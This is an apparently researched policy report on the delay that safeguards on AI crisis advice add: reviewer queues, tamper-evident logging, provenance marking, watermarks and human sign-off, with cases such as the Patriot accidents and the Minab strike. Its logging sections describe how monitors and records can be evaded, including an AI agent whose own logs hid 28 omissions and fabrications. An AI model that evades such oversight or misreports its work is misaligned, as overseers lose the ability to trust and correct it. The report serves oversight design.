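| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50% | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 57 minutes | 60 minutes |

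Going from 18 items an hour to 19 doubles the mean time, because a reviewer who is almost always busy has few chances to catch up after a run of long items. At 20 an hour, the queue would grow without limit.

The formula holds only under strict assumptions:

- Items arrive at random, independently of each other, at a steady average rate that is below the reviewer's capacity.
- Review times vary randomly in an "exponential" pattern, with many short reviews and a few very long ones.
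- One reviewer takes the items in order of arrival, and the queue can be any length.
- The system has run long enough for the averages to settle.

Several of these assumptions would not hold in a crisis. Reports come in bursts, which makes queues longer than the formula predicts. But at 19 items an hour, a queue that starts empty takes days to reach its average length, so the 60-minute figure could be much too high for a short crisis. The formula is more useful for showing why a heavily loaded reviewer is a risk than for forecasting a particular delay.

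In a US Air Force experiment, AI systems offered more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, according to Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*. A person who reviewed 20 solutions an hour would need more than 300 hours. Before a headquarters can estimate how long review will take, it has to decide how much of an AI system's output needs review.

The delay can be reduced at little expense. If two reviewers split the 19 items evenly, each would receive 9.5 an hour, and the mean time would fall from 60 minutes to less than six. A single reviewer could also take urgent items first. As long as these were rare, an urgent item would wait only for the reviewer to finish the current one, and would take about six minutes in total even at 19 arrivals an hour. Routine items would still have long waits.

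### Average delay and worst-case delay

A leader facing a deadline needs to know how often a check will take longer than the time to spare, which an average may not show. Under the assumptions of the simple queue, *The M/M/1 system* shows that the chance of an item taking more than *a* times the mean is e^−a, where e is about 2.718. For three times the mean, the chance is about 5%. With 18 arrivals an hour, one item in 20 would take more than 90 minutes.

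Suppose a decision can wait 40 minutes for an assessment that must pass through this reviewer. The mean delay of 30 minutes is within that limit, but the chance of a delay over 40 minutes is e^(−40/30), or 26%, so about one decision in four would be late. With ten arrivals an hour, the chance would be about one in 800. The reviewer works at the same speed in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how many other items arrive.

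Safeguards can also break down, and the delay then depends on whether they are "fail-open", meaning work continues without them, or "fail-closed", meaning work stops until they are repaired. For example, an automatic check might take a second but break once in every 200 uses and need two hours to repair. If it is fail-closed, breakdowns add an average of 36 seconds per use, but a leader who faces one during a crisis loses two hours. If it is fail-open, the leader loses almost no time, but one item in 200 goes through unchecked.

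A close parallel in the air tasking cycle involves late documents rather than broken safeguards. The joint headquarters updates its master list of valid targets twice a day. Conner and colleagues note that air planners can, at least in theory, keep working if an update doesn't arrive. But if the air commander's daily directive is late, the planners have no guidance for choosing targets, which delays the rest of the cycle.

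Carrying on can also be dangerous. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that planners with an obsolete list may strike something that has since moved to the no-strike list, killing civilians or friendly forces. An adversary who knew how a control fails could also try to break a fail-open control to remove the check, or trigger a fail-closed one to stop the work. The best choice depends on whether the decision can wait for a repair and how much harm an unchecked error could do.

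### Leaders' attention

Clock time also doesn't measure how much of the decision-maker's attention a safeguard takes. Two analysts might spend an hour checking an assessment while planners write options, then tell the president in one sentence that its main claim rests on a single source. The check takes two hours of work but only a few seconds of the president's attention. A program might scan the same assessment in a second and attach 40 warnings. The president would need several minutes to read them, which may be all the time available during a missile attack.

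Staff can divide most checks among themselves, but a leader can't delegate the final judgment in the same way. If two assessments disagree, someone has to explain the difference and the leader has to weigh it. It is therefore worth recording how many minutes of the leader's attention a safeguard takes, as well as how much delay it adds.

Leaders and officers with little attention to spare may ignore a safeguard. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that officers learn to double-check what they receive, sometimes after painful mistakes, but that time pressure and the volume of information make this harder. AI could help by bringing the sources together, but it could also lead officers to assume that the system has already checked them. Forty warnings on every document would probably make that worse, because people would stop reading them. The safeguard would then take little time because it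 was being ignored, and it would do little good.

### Choosing the baseline

The delay a safeguard adds depends on what you assume the process would be without it. In the air tasking cycle, planners now need an estimated 12 to 18 hours to assign and schedule aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that an AI tool could draft the schedule in minutes and that the whole step, including human review and revisions, might take a few hours.

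Suppose the AI needs ten minutes to write a draft and people need another two hours and 50 minutes to review and revise it. The step then takes 18 times as long as it would with unchecked AI, but still nine to 15 hours less than it did before AI. The time saved over the whole cycle could be smaller, because people would still have to match weapons to targets during the same stage. The estimate is also a forecast, since nobody has yet built the complete tool that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe.

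Unchecked AI is the right baseline for deciding whether to keep the review, because the alternative is to drop it. If a government wants to know whether it can adopt AI, keep its checks and still decide faster than it does today, the right baseline is its process before AI. Someone making the speed objection would add that the comparison with a rival is the one that counts, because a rival that skips the review saves two hours and 50 minutes on this step, however much faster both sides have become.

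But the comparison with unchecked AI has to include the time lost to errors. Some missiles require specially qualified pilots, and squadrons often keep records of those qualifications locally, where a scheduling tool may not have access to them. If the tool assigned an unqualified pilot to such a mission and nobody reviewed the schedule, the squadron would have to send it back. Planners would then have to find another crew, and perhaps another tanker aircraft, with less time left before the flight. A rival that skipped its reviews would have to do the same kind of rework.

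A headquarters may also lose the old process as a fallback. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that once commanders have seen how fast AI can move information, they may cut the people and the time they allow for judgment. If the software failed, a headquarters that had reassigned its schedulers would have too few people to go back to a 12-to-18-hour process.

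## Logging and provenance marking

Software does nearly all logging and provenance marking, most of it in milliseconds. When these safeguards delay a decision, it is usually because a person has to read something or a computer is waiting for a network.

### What goes into the log

A log of AI advice should let an investigator reconstruct what the AI adviser told people and on what basis. Each time someone uses the system, the software writes an entry containing:

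- the prompt, meaning the user's question and any standing instructions
- the sources the system retrieved
- the version of the model and its settings
- the output
- who saw the output, and when

Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* proposes similar rules for the US military. Every output would carry a timestamp and the name of a supervising operator, and would stay in a central log for at least five years. In crisis planning, the log would also hold a brief justification from the officer who approved the advice. A person has to write the justification, so it is the requirement most likely to add minutes. A rule could let an officer in a hurry dictate it after passing the advice on.

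*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a fuller design for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. The recorder also logs which safety rules the system applied to each step. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because suppliers may forbid customers to log it and its form varies between models. An investigator could therefore see what an AI adviser recommended and which documents it had consulted, but might have to infer why it made the recommendation.

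The adviser can display its answer and send a copy to a separate logging program, which saves it while the user reads. However, a crash can destroy entries the program hasn't saved yet. A stricter design saves the entry before displaying the answer, so the user must wait for the save.

### How a hash chain exposes tampering

An official who gave or followed bad advice has a motive to edit the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The software builds the chain as follows:

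1. It writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry, then calculates the hash of the second entry, copied string included.
3. It copies the second hash into the third entry, and so on.

In symbols, hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁), where H is the hash function and hᵢ is the hash of entry i. If someone edits entry 2, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 3. To hide the edit, the person would have to rewrite every later entry. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) altered 2,000 test logs by editing, reordering, deleting or inserting entries, and the software detected the change every time.

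A change to the last entry in the chain can go undetected because there is no later entry to reveal it. Someone who controls the storage could also recalculate the whole chain. Both problems can be addressed by regularly sending the latest hash to another party. Bindschaedler and colleagues post one to a public blockchain after every 100 entries, but a government might be able to use another agency's server instead. A rebuilt chain would not match the hashes held by the other agency.

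None of this protects against missing entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's records. A hash-chained log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The logging program should therefore run separately from the adviser, ideally under the control of people who don't operate the adviser.

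### What logging costs

Nakrani measured about 22 microseconds (millionths of a second) to record each entry in a hash chain, 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds it took to add an entry to a plain list. Nobody would notice either delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 48 microseconds for their full system and 20 for ordinary logging. About one entry in 100 took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to seal and sign a batch.

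At these figures, an AI adviser that made 1,000 entries while preparing an assessment would add about a third of a second in total, even if the user had to wait for every entry. Both tests ran on single machines with mostly simulated work, and a busy government network would be slower, but the delay would have to grow several hundredfold to reach two minutes.

Storing and searching the log is the larger burden. In 2026 the White House replaced a federal rule on cybersecurity logs, criticising the old rule in a memo for making agencies keep "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", CyberScoop reported. A log that nobody can search is of little use to investigators, and even less to people who need an answer quickly. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the safety check on a harmful action, they got 79 matches, only one of them relevant. Searching by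 labelled fields returned only the relevant match.

A log mainly helps people review a decision later, and it deters misuse by those who know they are leaving a record. It helps correct an error during a crisis only if someone reads it in time. Suppose an intelligence agency learns on the third day of a crisis that an informant invented a report. If the log links each assessment to its sources, staff can quickly find the assessments that relied on the report instead of asking every analyst, although somebody would still have to correct those assessments. In Nakrani's test, the software traced a conclusion back through 100,000 linked entries in 0.11 seconds.

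### Would a log make advice less candid?

A minister who asks an AI adviser what would happen if the country abandoned an ally may not want the question to surface in a leak or an inquiry. People who worry about being logged may ask less frank questions or turn to a tool that keeps no record. If they go back to slower methods, logging could also slow the decision.

The tapes of the Cuban missile crisis support both the case for keeping records and the worry that people speak less freely when recorded. Kennedy recorded many of the meetings, so historians can check the participants' memoirs against the tapes, but most of his advisers spoke freely without knowing they were being recorded.

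US federal records rules already leave room for private exploration. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* states that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, but a prompt or output may become one if, for example, an agency relies on it for a decision or circulates it. Agencies may destroy some "transitory" records once they no longer need them. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reported the guidance in August.

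Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, argue that agencies which create no records of their AI interactions effectively insulate their decisions from oversight. This is a strong point for crisis advice, since the decision may be whether to go to war. Agencies can also keep a full log and limit who reads it. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each entry has its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of 1,000 would receive three keys. A court that obtained the master key for a batch could still open every entry in it, so officials would need legal protection as well as encryption before they could count on privacy.

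### Labels, signatures, watermarks and citations

Readers need to know when AI wrote a text because the text may sound better than it is. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight.

A label is the simplest provenance mark. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, puts a frame reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products that no person has touched. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label distinguishes between a machine analysing the image and a machine distributing the result. Software fills in the label automatically. The agency's director said in June 2025 that commanders, the defense secretary and the president needed this information so that they could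 "possibly ask additional questions".

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, extends the idea to all those agencies. They must tell recipients of data when AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless security or operational reasons prevent this. The rule may not last, because the directive carries out a Biden-era memorandum that President Trump replaced in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

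A cryptographic signature is harder to forge than a plain label, which anyone can delete or fake. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, explains the main system for images and video. A camera or editing program attaches a statement of where the file came from and what has changed since. It ties the statement to the file with a hash and signs it with a secret key. A recipient with the matching public key can then check that nobody has altered the file or the statement.

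A valid signature does not prove that a provenance statement is complete. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes how, without any code-breaking, an AI-generated image can carry a validly signed statement that leaves out its AI origin.

Signing is very fast. *An Empirical Evaluation of Signing and Verification Performance of Verifiable Credential Formats* (2026) measured 0.037 milliseconds for the signature on a simple digital credential, about a quarter of the time for the whole signing process. Checking a signature took 0.041 milliseconds in *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). According to that paper, an existing tool that consults an online register takes 100 to 500 milliseconds per software package, depending on the network, and nearly all of that time is spent waiting for the register.

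A statistical watermark hides the mark in the choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, after giving every possible token a score. In the most common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and the rest at each step, and the software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Someone with the key can later count them. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary and a text of T tokens contains W green ones, the test statistic is

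z = (W − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If the green list is a quarter of the vocabulary, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green tokens. If the text contains 90, z is about 6.5, and the probability of that happening by chance is less than one in a million. Short texts provide much less evidence.

Ceppi and Sanchez (2026), in *Flip, Don't Shuffle*, timed three watermarks on passages of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, using a small model and one consumer graphics card:

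| Watermark | Time added | Share of writing time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Their own method | 9 to 76 milliseconds | Under 1% |
| SynthID, from Google | 80 to 148 milliseconds | 0.6% to 4.4% |
| A version of KGW, an older design | 1.8 seconds for one request, 27.7 seconds for 16 at once | 57% and 869% |

One older watermarking method was slow, but newer ones add little delay. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another recent design adds 4% to 5% to the time an answer takes, or up to half a second for a ten-second answer.

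Some watermarks work by rewriting finished text with synonyms. *Adaptive Co-Serving LLM Watermarking on Modern Inference Engines* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cuts the delay for this type to 0.9 seconds by marking finished sentences while the model writes the next ones. The rival method that best preserved the quality of the text had a delay of more than five seconds. The new software protects names and other key information, but the approach still seems unsuitable for intelligence analysis, where words such as "likely" have set meanings. A watermark adds little for a reader who can already see a label, and is most useful when somebody has copied the text into another document without the label.

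Source citations let readers check individual claims. The system already has a record of the documents it retrieved, so listing them takes almost no time. Another contributor to The Cipher Brief argues that organisations should track both where data came from and what has happened to it since, because a model can give confident-sounding but bad answers from stale or poisoned sources. A hash can prove that a cited document is the one the system used, but a person or another program still has to judge whether the document supports the claim.

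### The reader's time

A reader may notice a label in a second but take much longer to act on it. If the label prompts a two-minute phone call to the analyst responsible, that takes as long as signing more than 800,000 documents at the speed measured above. Checking ten citations at a minute each would take ten minutes.

Staff can keep most of this time from delaying the decision by following up the marks before the final briefing. Labels can also lose their effect if AI was used on every page of a briefing, because readers can't tell from the label "AI-assisted" alone which page to doubt. A label as specific as the geospatial agency's is more useful.

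### Checks before the answer appears

Software can also check an AI adviser's output before anyone sees it. Unlike a log, such a check can stop an error before anyone acts on it. In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis described a similar plan for the agency's analysts, in which AI "coworkers" would compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, according to Defense One.

The delay depends on the kind of check. A program can confirm that a cited document exists and that its hash matches the log. Nakrani's software verified log entries at about 12 microseconds each, so 100 entries would take about a millisecond, plus the time to fetch the documents. Judging whether a document supports a claim requires a second language model. Ceppi and Sanchez's graphics card took about three seconds to write 128 tokens, so a short verdict might take roughly that long on modest hardware.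 Reading a long draft would add time, and a government's faster machines would reduce it.

Much of this work can happen during the writing. The checker can examine each sentence while the adviser writes the next, in the same way as Dang and colleagues' watermark, so the user waits only for the check on the last sentence. A check for contradictions across the whole document can't finish until the draft is complete. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) describes the same limit for some watermark detectors.

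False alarms can cause more delay than the check itself. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, an assessment with 50 sound claims has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm. Most such assessments will then have to wait for a person if the system holds back the whole document until someone clears the flag. If the system instead shows the document with the doubtful claim highlighted, staff can use the rest in the meantime.

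### When the log stops working

A government that wants a complete record could make logging fail-closed, so that its AI adviser stops whenever logging stops. A logging failure during a crisis could then cause hours of delay.

Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid part of this problem. If their recorder can't reach the blockchain that holds its hashes, it keeps writing entries locally and sends the hashes later. Until then, an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite more entries undetected. At one entry a second and one hash per 100 entries, a two-hour outage would expose 7,200 entries instead of the usual 100.

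If the local disk fails, a second one can take over. If both fail, the system could display its answers with a warning that it isn't recording them, and staff could save copies by hand. An insider might break the log on purpose to hide something, so the system should also alert someone outside the team when logging fails. Stopping the adviser when logging fails is reasonable if leaders have days to decide and staff can work without it for a while, but much harder to defend if leaders have only minutes.

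### Moving advice between classified networks

Governments keep secret material on separate networks, and an AI adviser on one network may produce output that people on another network need. Under ODNI's directive, if a system could reveal classified data it has been exposed to, its output must carry the highest classification of any of that data. A summary of newspaper articles could therefore be marked top secret. Staff may apply a lower marking where existing guidance allows it, but someone may have to read the text to decide.

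That review can delay the decision. In the invented crisis staff described earlier, the diplomats could start their call to an ally 15 minutes late without delaying the leader's decision. If they first needed a 20-minute review to share the AI adviser's assessment, the decision would come five minutes late.

Most of this delay comes from secrecy rules and would remain if the government dropped provenance marking. Good records might even shorten it, because a reviewer who can see that a paragraph rests on three newspaper articles has less to worry about than one who must guess its sources. Marking does complicate transfers between networks, because converting a file to a new format can break its signature, and the receiving network may be unable to reach the register that would confirm it. Staff can avoid both problems by having the transfer system sign the new copy and by storing the necessary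 keys on each network before a crisis.

### Doubtful video and Carnegie's Taiwan exercise

Foreign video is the hardest case, since a government can't make an adversary or a stranger with a phone sign their footage. Chivvis and Kavanagh explored the problem in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They took a group of technology and regional experts through an exercise in which China blockades Taiwan, and asked how AI would affect the speed of decisions, misperception, groupthink and the balance between government agencies.

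One of their examples was a fake video of Chinese security forces arresting Taiwan's president. They thought the video could create immediate pressure in Congress for a tougher response while officials were still unsure whether it was real. Proof that it was fake might come too late to calm the public.

Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that AI could slow decisions as well as speed them up. Experts who were offered a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and predicted the consequences immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it recommended what it did. They also wanted to weigh its advice against that of the people in the room, which gave them one more opinion to consider.

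The exercise was a structured discussion with no comparison group without AI, and the article gives no timings, so it shows how delay could arise but not how much to expect. The experts lost time to unanswered questions about the assistant rather than to any safeguard. A record of the model's sources, version and test results, prepared beforehand, would have answered some of those questions. Chivvis and Kavanagh, however, stress training and earlier experience with such tools.

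Signed credentials would help less with the video. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads to websites remove them, so a missing credential proves nothing. Credentials that survive can also be unreliable. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) found that an attacker could replace the timestamp without detection and that some checking programs still accepted keys known to be compromised. A check may also produce no answer. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists "indeterminate" as a possible result, with a probable registry timeout as the explanation.

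Analysts would then have to compare the clip with other footage, look for signs of editing and ask people who might know. That could take hours, though in the Carnegie scenario a call to the Taiwanese president's office might establish within minutes whether the arrest was real, if the phone lines still worked. Leaders need to wait only if the answer would change what they do. While the analysts worked, they could put forces on alert or consult allies, and hold back any step that made sense only if the arrest was real.

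## Human sign-off

Unlike logging and marking, sign-off needs a person, and the delay depends on what that person's approval means. The term covers three different acts:

- The leader's decision, in which a president or minister chooses what to do.
- Staff approval, in which an officer agrees that a piece of advice may go to the next level.
- A source check, in which someone compares the advice with the evidence behind it and looks for errors.

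For a one-page assessment, the three might compare as follows. The times for approval and checking are rough estimates, not measurements:

| Act | Time | Would it happen without AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader's decision | Minutes to days, depending on the crisis | Yes |
| Staff approval | Seconds to a few minutes, plus any wait for the officer | Usually, but a separate approval for AI-written advice would be new |
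| Source check | Ten minutes to several hours | Partly, since supervisors already check some of what analysts write |

Leaving the decision to the leader adds no delay, because the advice is meant to inform that decision. Kennedy would have needed time to choose the quarantine even if a machine had drafted his options. A promise to keep "a human in the loop" may mean only that the leader decides. In that case, it adds time only if the alternative is to let AI act alone, which is an issue for weapons and for bans on AI in nuclear launch.

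Staff officers also approved papers before AI, so the process takes no longer if the officer who would have approved a human draft approves an AI adviser's draft instead. Requiring a new signature for AI-written advice does add a step, and waiting for a busy officer can take longer than the review itself. But the officer is on the staff, so nobody has to phone a supplier during an attack.

Some source checks are already compulsory. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) criticises a US strike on a school under that rule because the military relied on outdated intelligence. A commander who skips this check to save time neglects an existing duty, even if software proposed the target.

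The rules are less extensive outside targeting. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons but not systems that only advise. They want the directive to require a named, accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force. They also want operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. These repeated reviews would add substantial work and possibly delay.

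### A signature that checks nothing

An approval quick enough to add no delay may also be too quick to catch errors. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so an officer who approves a 600-word assessment after 20 seconds has had time to read only about 80 words. The leader may still trust the assessment more because the officer signed it.

Israeli personnel reportedly approved recommendations from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, after about 20 seconds, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. The Israeli military called the figures in the original press reports "baseless in fact". Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also consider the claim that operators had only seconds to decide probably incorrect.

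Checks that catch more errors take longer. As an invented example, suppose 5 in every 100 assessments contain a serious error, a one-minute skim catches 10% of these errors, and a 20-minute check catches 80%. Per 100 assessments, the skim misses 4.5 errors and the full check misses one. The full check takes about 32 hours more in total, or about nine hours for each additional error caught. That is worth the time if the error would have sent a missile to the wrong building, but hard to justify if it concerned the fuel stocks of a unit that isn't due to move.

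More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made this mistake more often when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a better model halves the error rate in the example to 2.5 in 100. If reviewers who rarely find anything wrong now catch only half of the errors, 1.25 in 100 will get through, slightly more than before.

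Reviewers can also make things worse by rejecting good advice, a tendency called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgment instead.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

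Evidence on how soldiers handle AI advice is scarce, and Kahn and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to measure automation bias directly in a military population. In May 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, they limited the comparison group to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

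Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds a supposed team member, either an AI or a human analyst, then offered a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong. Participants could keep their answer or change it. The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice against the picture:

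| Measure | Cadets | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds with AI advice in which people switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The third row is a more useful measure of automation bias than the second, which also counts rounds in which the AI was right and no one could have erred by following it. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about half as often as the public.

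Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than chance with two possible answers, and people who can't do a task have good reason to follow advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, and the gap remained. They could not adjust for the three years between the two surveys, during which AI became far more familiar.

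They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and so had nothing to change.

Cadets in the experiment changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, which supports testing systems before a crisis. The description made almost no difference to the public. A line on the screen about a system's test record takes a second or two to read and seems to affect how much trained people rely on the system. The description in the experiment was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so a misleading test record would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

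Everyone in the study had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which is one way to make people think for themselves. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti concluded that the most effective designs prompt users to question and verify the AI's output. But no group in the study saw the advice first, so the experiment can't show how many errors answering first prevented.

It also can't show how much time thinking first would add in a crisis. Judging an aircraft took at most ten seconds, while an analyst might need an hour to write an assessment from scratch. In a lighter version, the officer would write one sentence on what the reports seem to mean before opening the AI's draft. That would take minutes, mostly to skim the reports, but it is unclear whether it would work as well.

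Time pressure probably makes it harder for people to check AI advice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, cites a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings for the finding that automation bias gets stronger as deadlines tighten. Kahn and colleagues extended the research from civilians to future officers and used two time limits. They analysed the difference between cadets and the public, not the effect of the three extra seconds, so their work doesn't settle how much checking improves with time.

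### The Patriot accidents of 2003

The hardest cases for human sign-off come from air defence. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. ARI, relying on a 2017 study by John Hawley, puts the time from detection to impact at less than ten seconds. It argues that the operator could not have understood the recommendation and overridden it in that time, so it hardly mattered whether the system was in automatic or manual mode.

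The Army responded by ordering crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In April a tactical director, the officer supervising engagements, ordered launchers to "ready" because a threat seemed to be approaching. He meant only to prepare them, but the change of status automatically started an engagement, and the missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley wrote that the director either didn't know this would happen or had forgotten it in the heat of the moment.

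The second accident shows why it matters where designers put an approval. The Army had added a human step, but an officer took it without realising that it would fire a missile. Office software can have the same problem. Maven can send out target assignments automatically, so an officer who clicks "approve" just to accept a draft could send assignments unintentionally. Separate buttons for accepting and sending, along with some practice, would remove that risk and add almost no time.

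The Tornado case is harder. More time might have let the crew identify the aircraft, but if it had been an enemy missile, waiting could have killed them. The objection that checks are too slow is strongest here, because a source check that takes minutes is impossible in a ten-second window. But this doesn't justify leaving an adviser to a president unchecked, since even the shortest national decision window is many times longer.

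### The five-second proposal

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks people. Operational commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay.

The five seconds come from research on situational awareness, which means knowing what is around you and what it is doing. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form a minimal picture, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven, after which extra time helps less and less. ARI's sources for this range are a 2017 laboratory experiment on how long drivers of automated cars need to understand the traffic around them and a 2011 Canadian report on identifying friend and foe in combat.

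Evidence from driving may not apply to decisions to fire a weapon. Drivers have years of practice at reading a road, and other drivers aren't trying to deceive them. A weapons operator may see only a symbol on a screen and have to decide whether it came from the sensor, the software or an enemy's deception.

The proposal also fits poorly with the Patriot accidents. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less can't process and override a recommendation, which suggests that five seconds would not be enough either. The exclusion for urgent defensive systems might well cover Patriot, in which case the rule would not have applied to the accidents that ARI uses as evidence. ARI does call five seconds a conservative minimum, and it says operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

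A five-second minimum before approval would barely delay crisis advice, but it would be nearly useless as a safeguard. Five seconds is about 1.4% of the six minutes a president might have during a missile attack, and enough time to read about 20 words. It would make more sense to base the minimum on the document's length. For example, software could block approval of a 600-word assessment for the first two and a half minutes, though an officer could still leave the page open and answer email instead of reading it.

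ARI's idea about defaults may be more useful. Under its rule, human approval would be the norm, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify the exception. A government could treat source checks the same way, so that an officer who skipped one would have to record a reason. Dictating a one-sentence reason takes a few seconds and makes the officer answerable for the choice.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

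The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 put human review of AI-assisted targeting under pressure. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said the military used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that AI greatly reduced targeting time.

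Accounts differ more on what the language model did. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps other software identify points of interest for intelligence officers and does not directly create targets.

On the first morning of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Agahi puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children. In July the Associated Press (2026) reported that at least one US missile had struck the school and that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings of its investigation.

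The best-supported explanation is that the targeting information was out of date. The US target database listed the site as an Iranian naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes there in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. Officials told The New York Times in March that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, but that human error was more likely.

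*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the normal review, based on accounts from former officials. A fixed site like this would probably have come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades and military lawyers had checked. Human reviewers would then have reviewed it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they would usually have asked for image-analysis software to compare old and new satellite pictures. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for this comparison.

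A later CNN report suggests that the review failed because people were in a hurry. Three sources told the network that the Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts that old intelligence needed fresh checks. Two of them said senior commanders ignored the alerts out of "expediency", to avoid significantly delaying the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). A senior officer had to approve each target before it could join a strike list, according to a summary of the CNN report by Harici, a Turkish news site.

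If CNN's anonymous sources are right, Minab is a clear case of approval without a source check. The process required a signature and included an automatic warning, but neither stopped the strike. The missing check might have been quick, since Albergotti notes that newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, and that an internet search could have revealed the school.

Even a short check can take a long time when there are many targets. At ten minutes each, 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours. Ten reviewers could finish in about two eight-hour days, but one would need 21. According to Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one. Other groups also reviewed targets, so this arithmetic is only an illustration, but it shows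 how staff cuts can make a check take so long that commanders feel they must skip it.

Commanders also had more time than a crew facing an incoming missile, because the United States and Israel chose when to start the war and buildings can't move. Planners could have left sites with old intelligence off the first day's list and struck them later if a check confirmed that they were military. Waiting might have given people or equipment inside time to leave, but that would have been a much smaller loss than failing to stop a missile.

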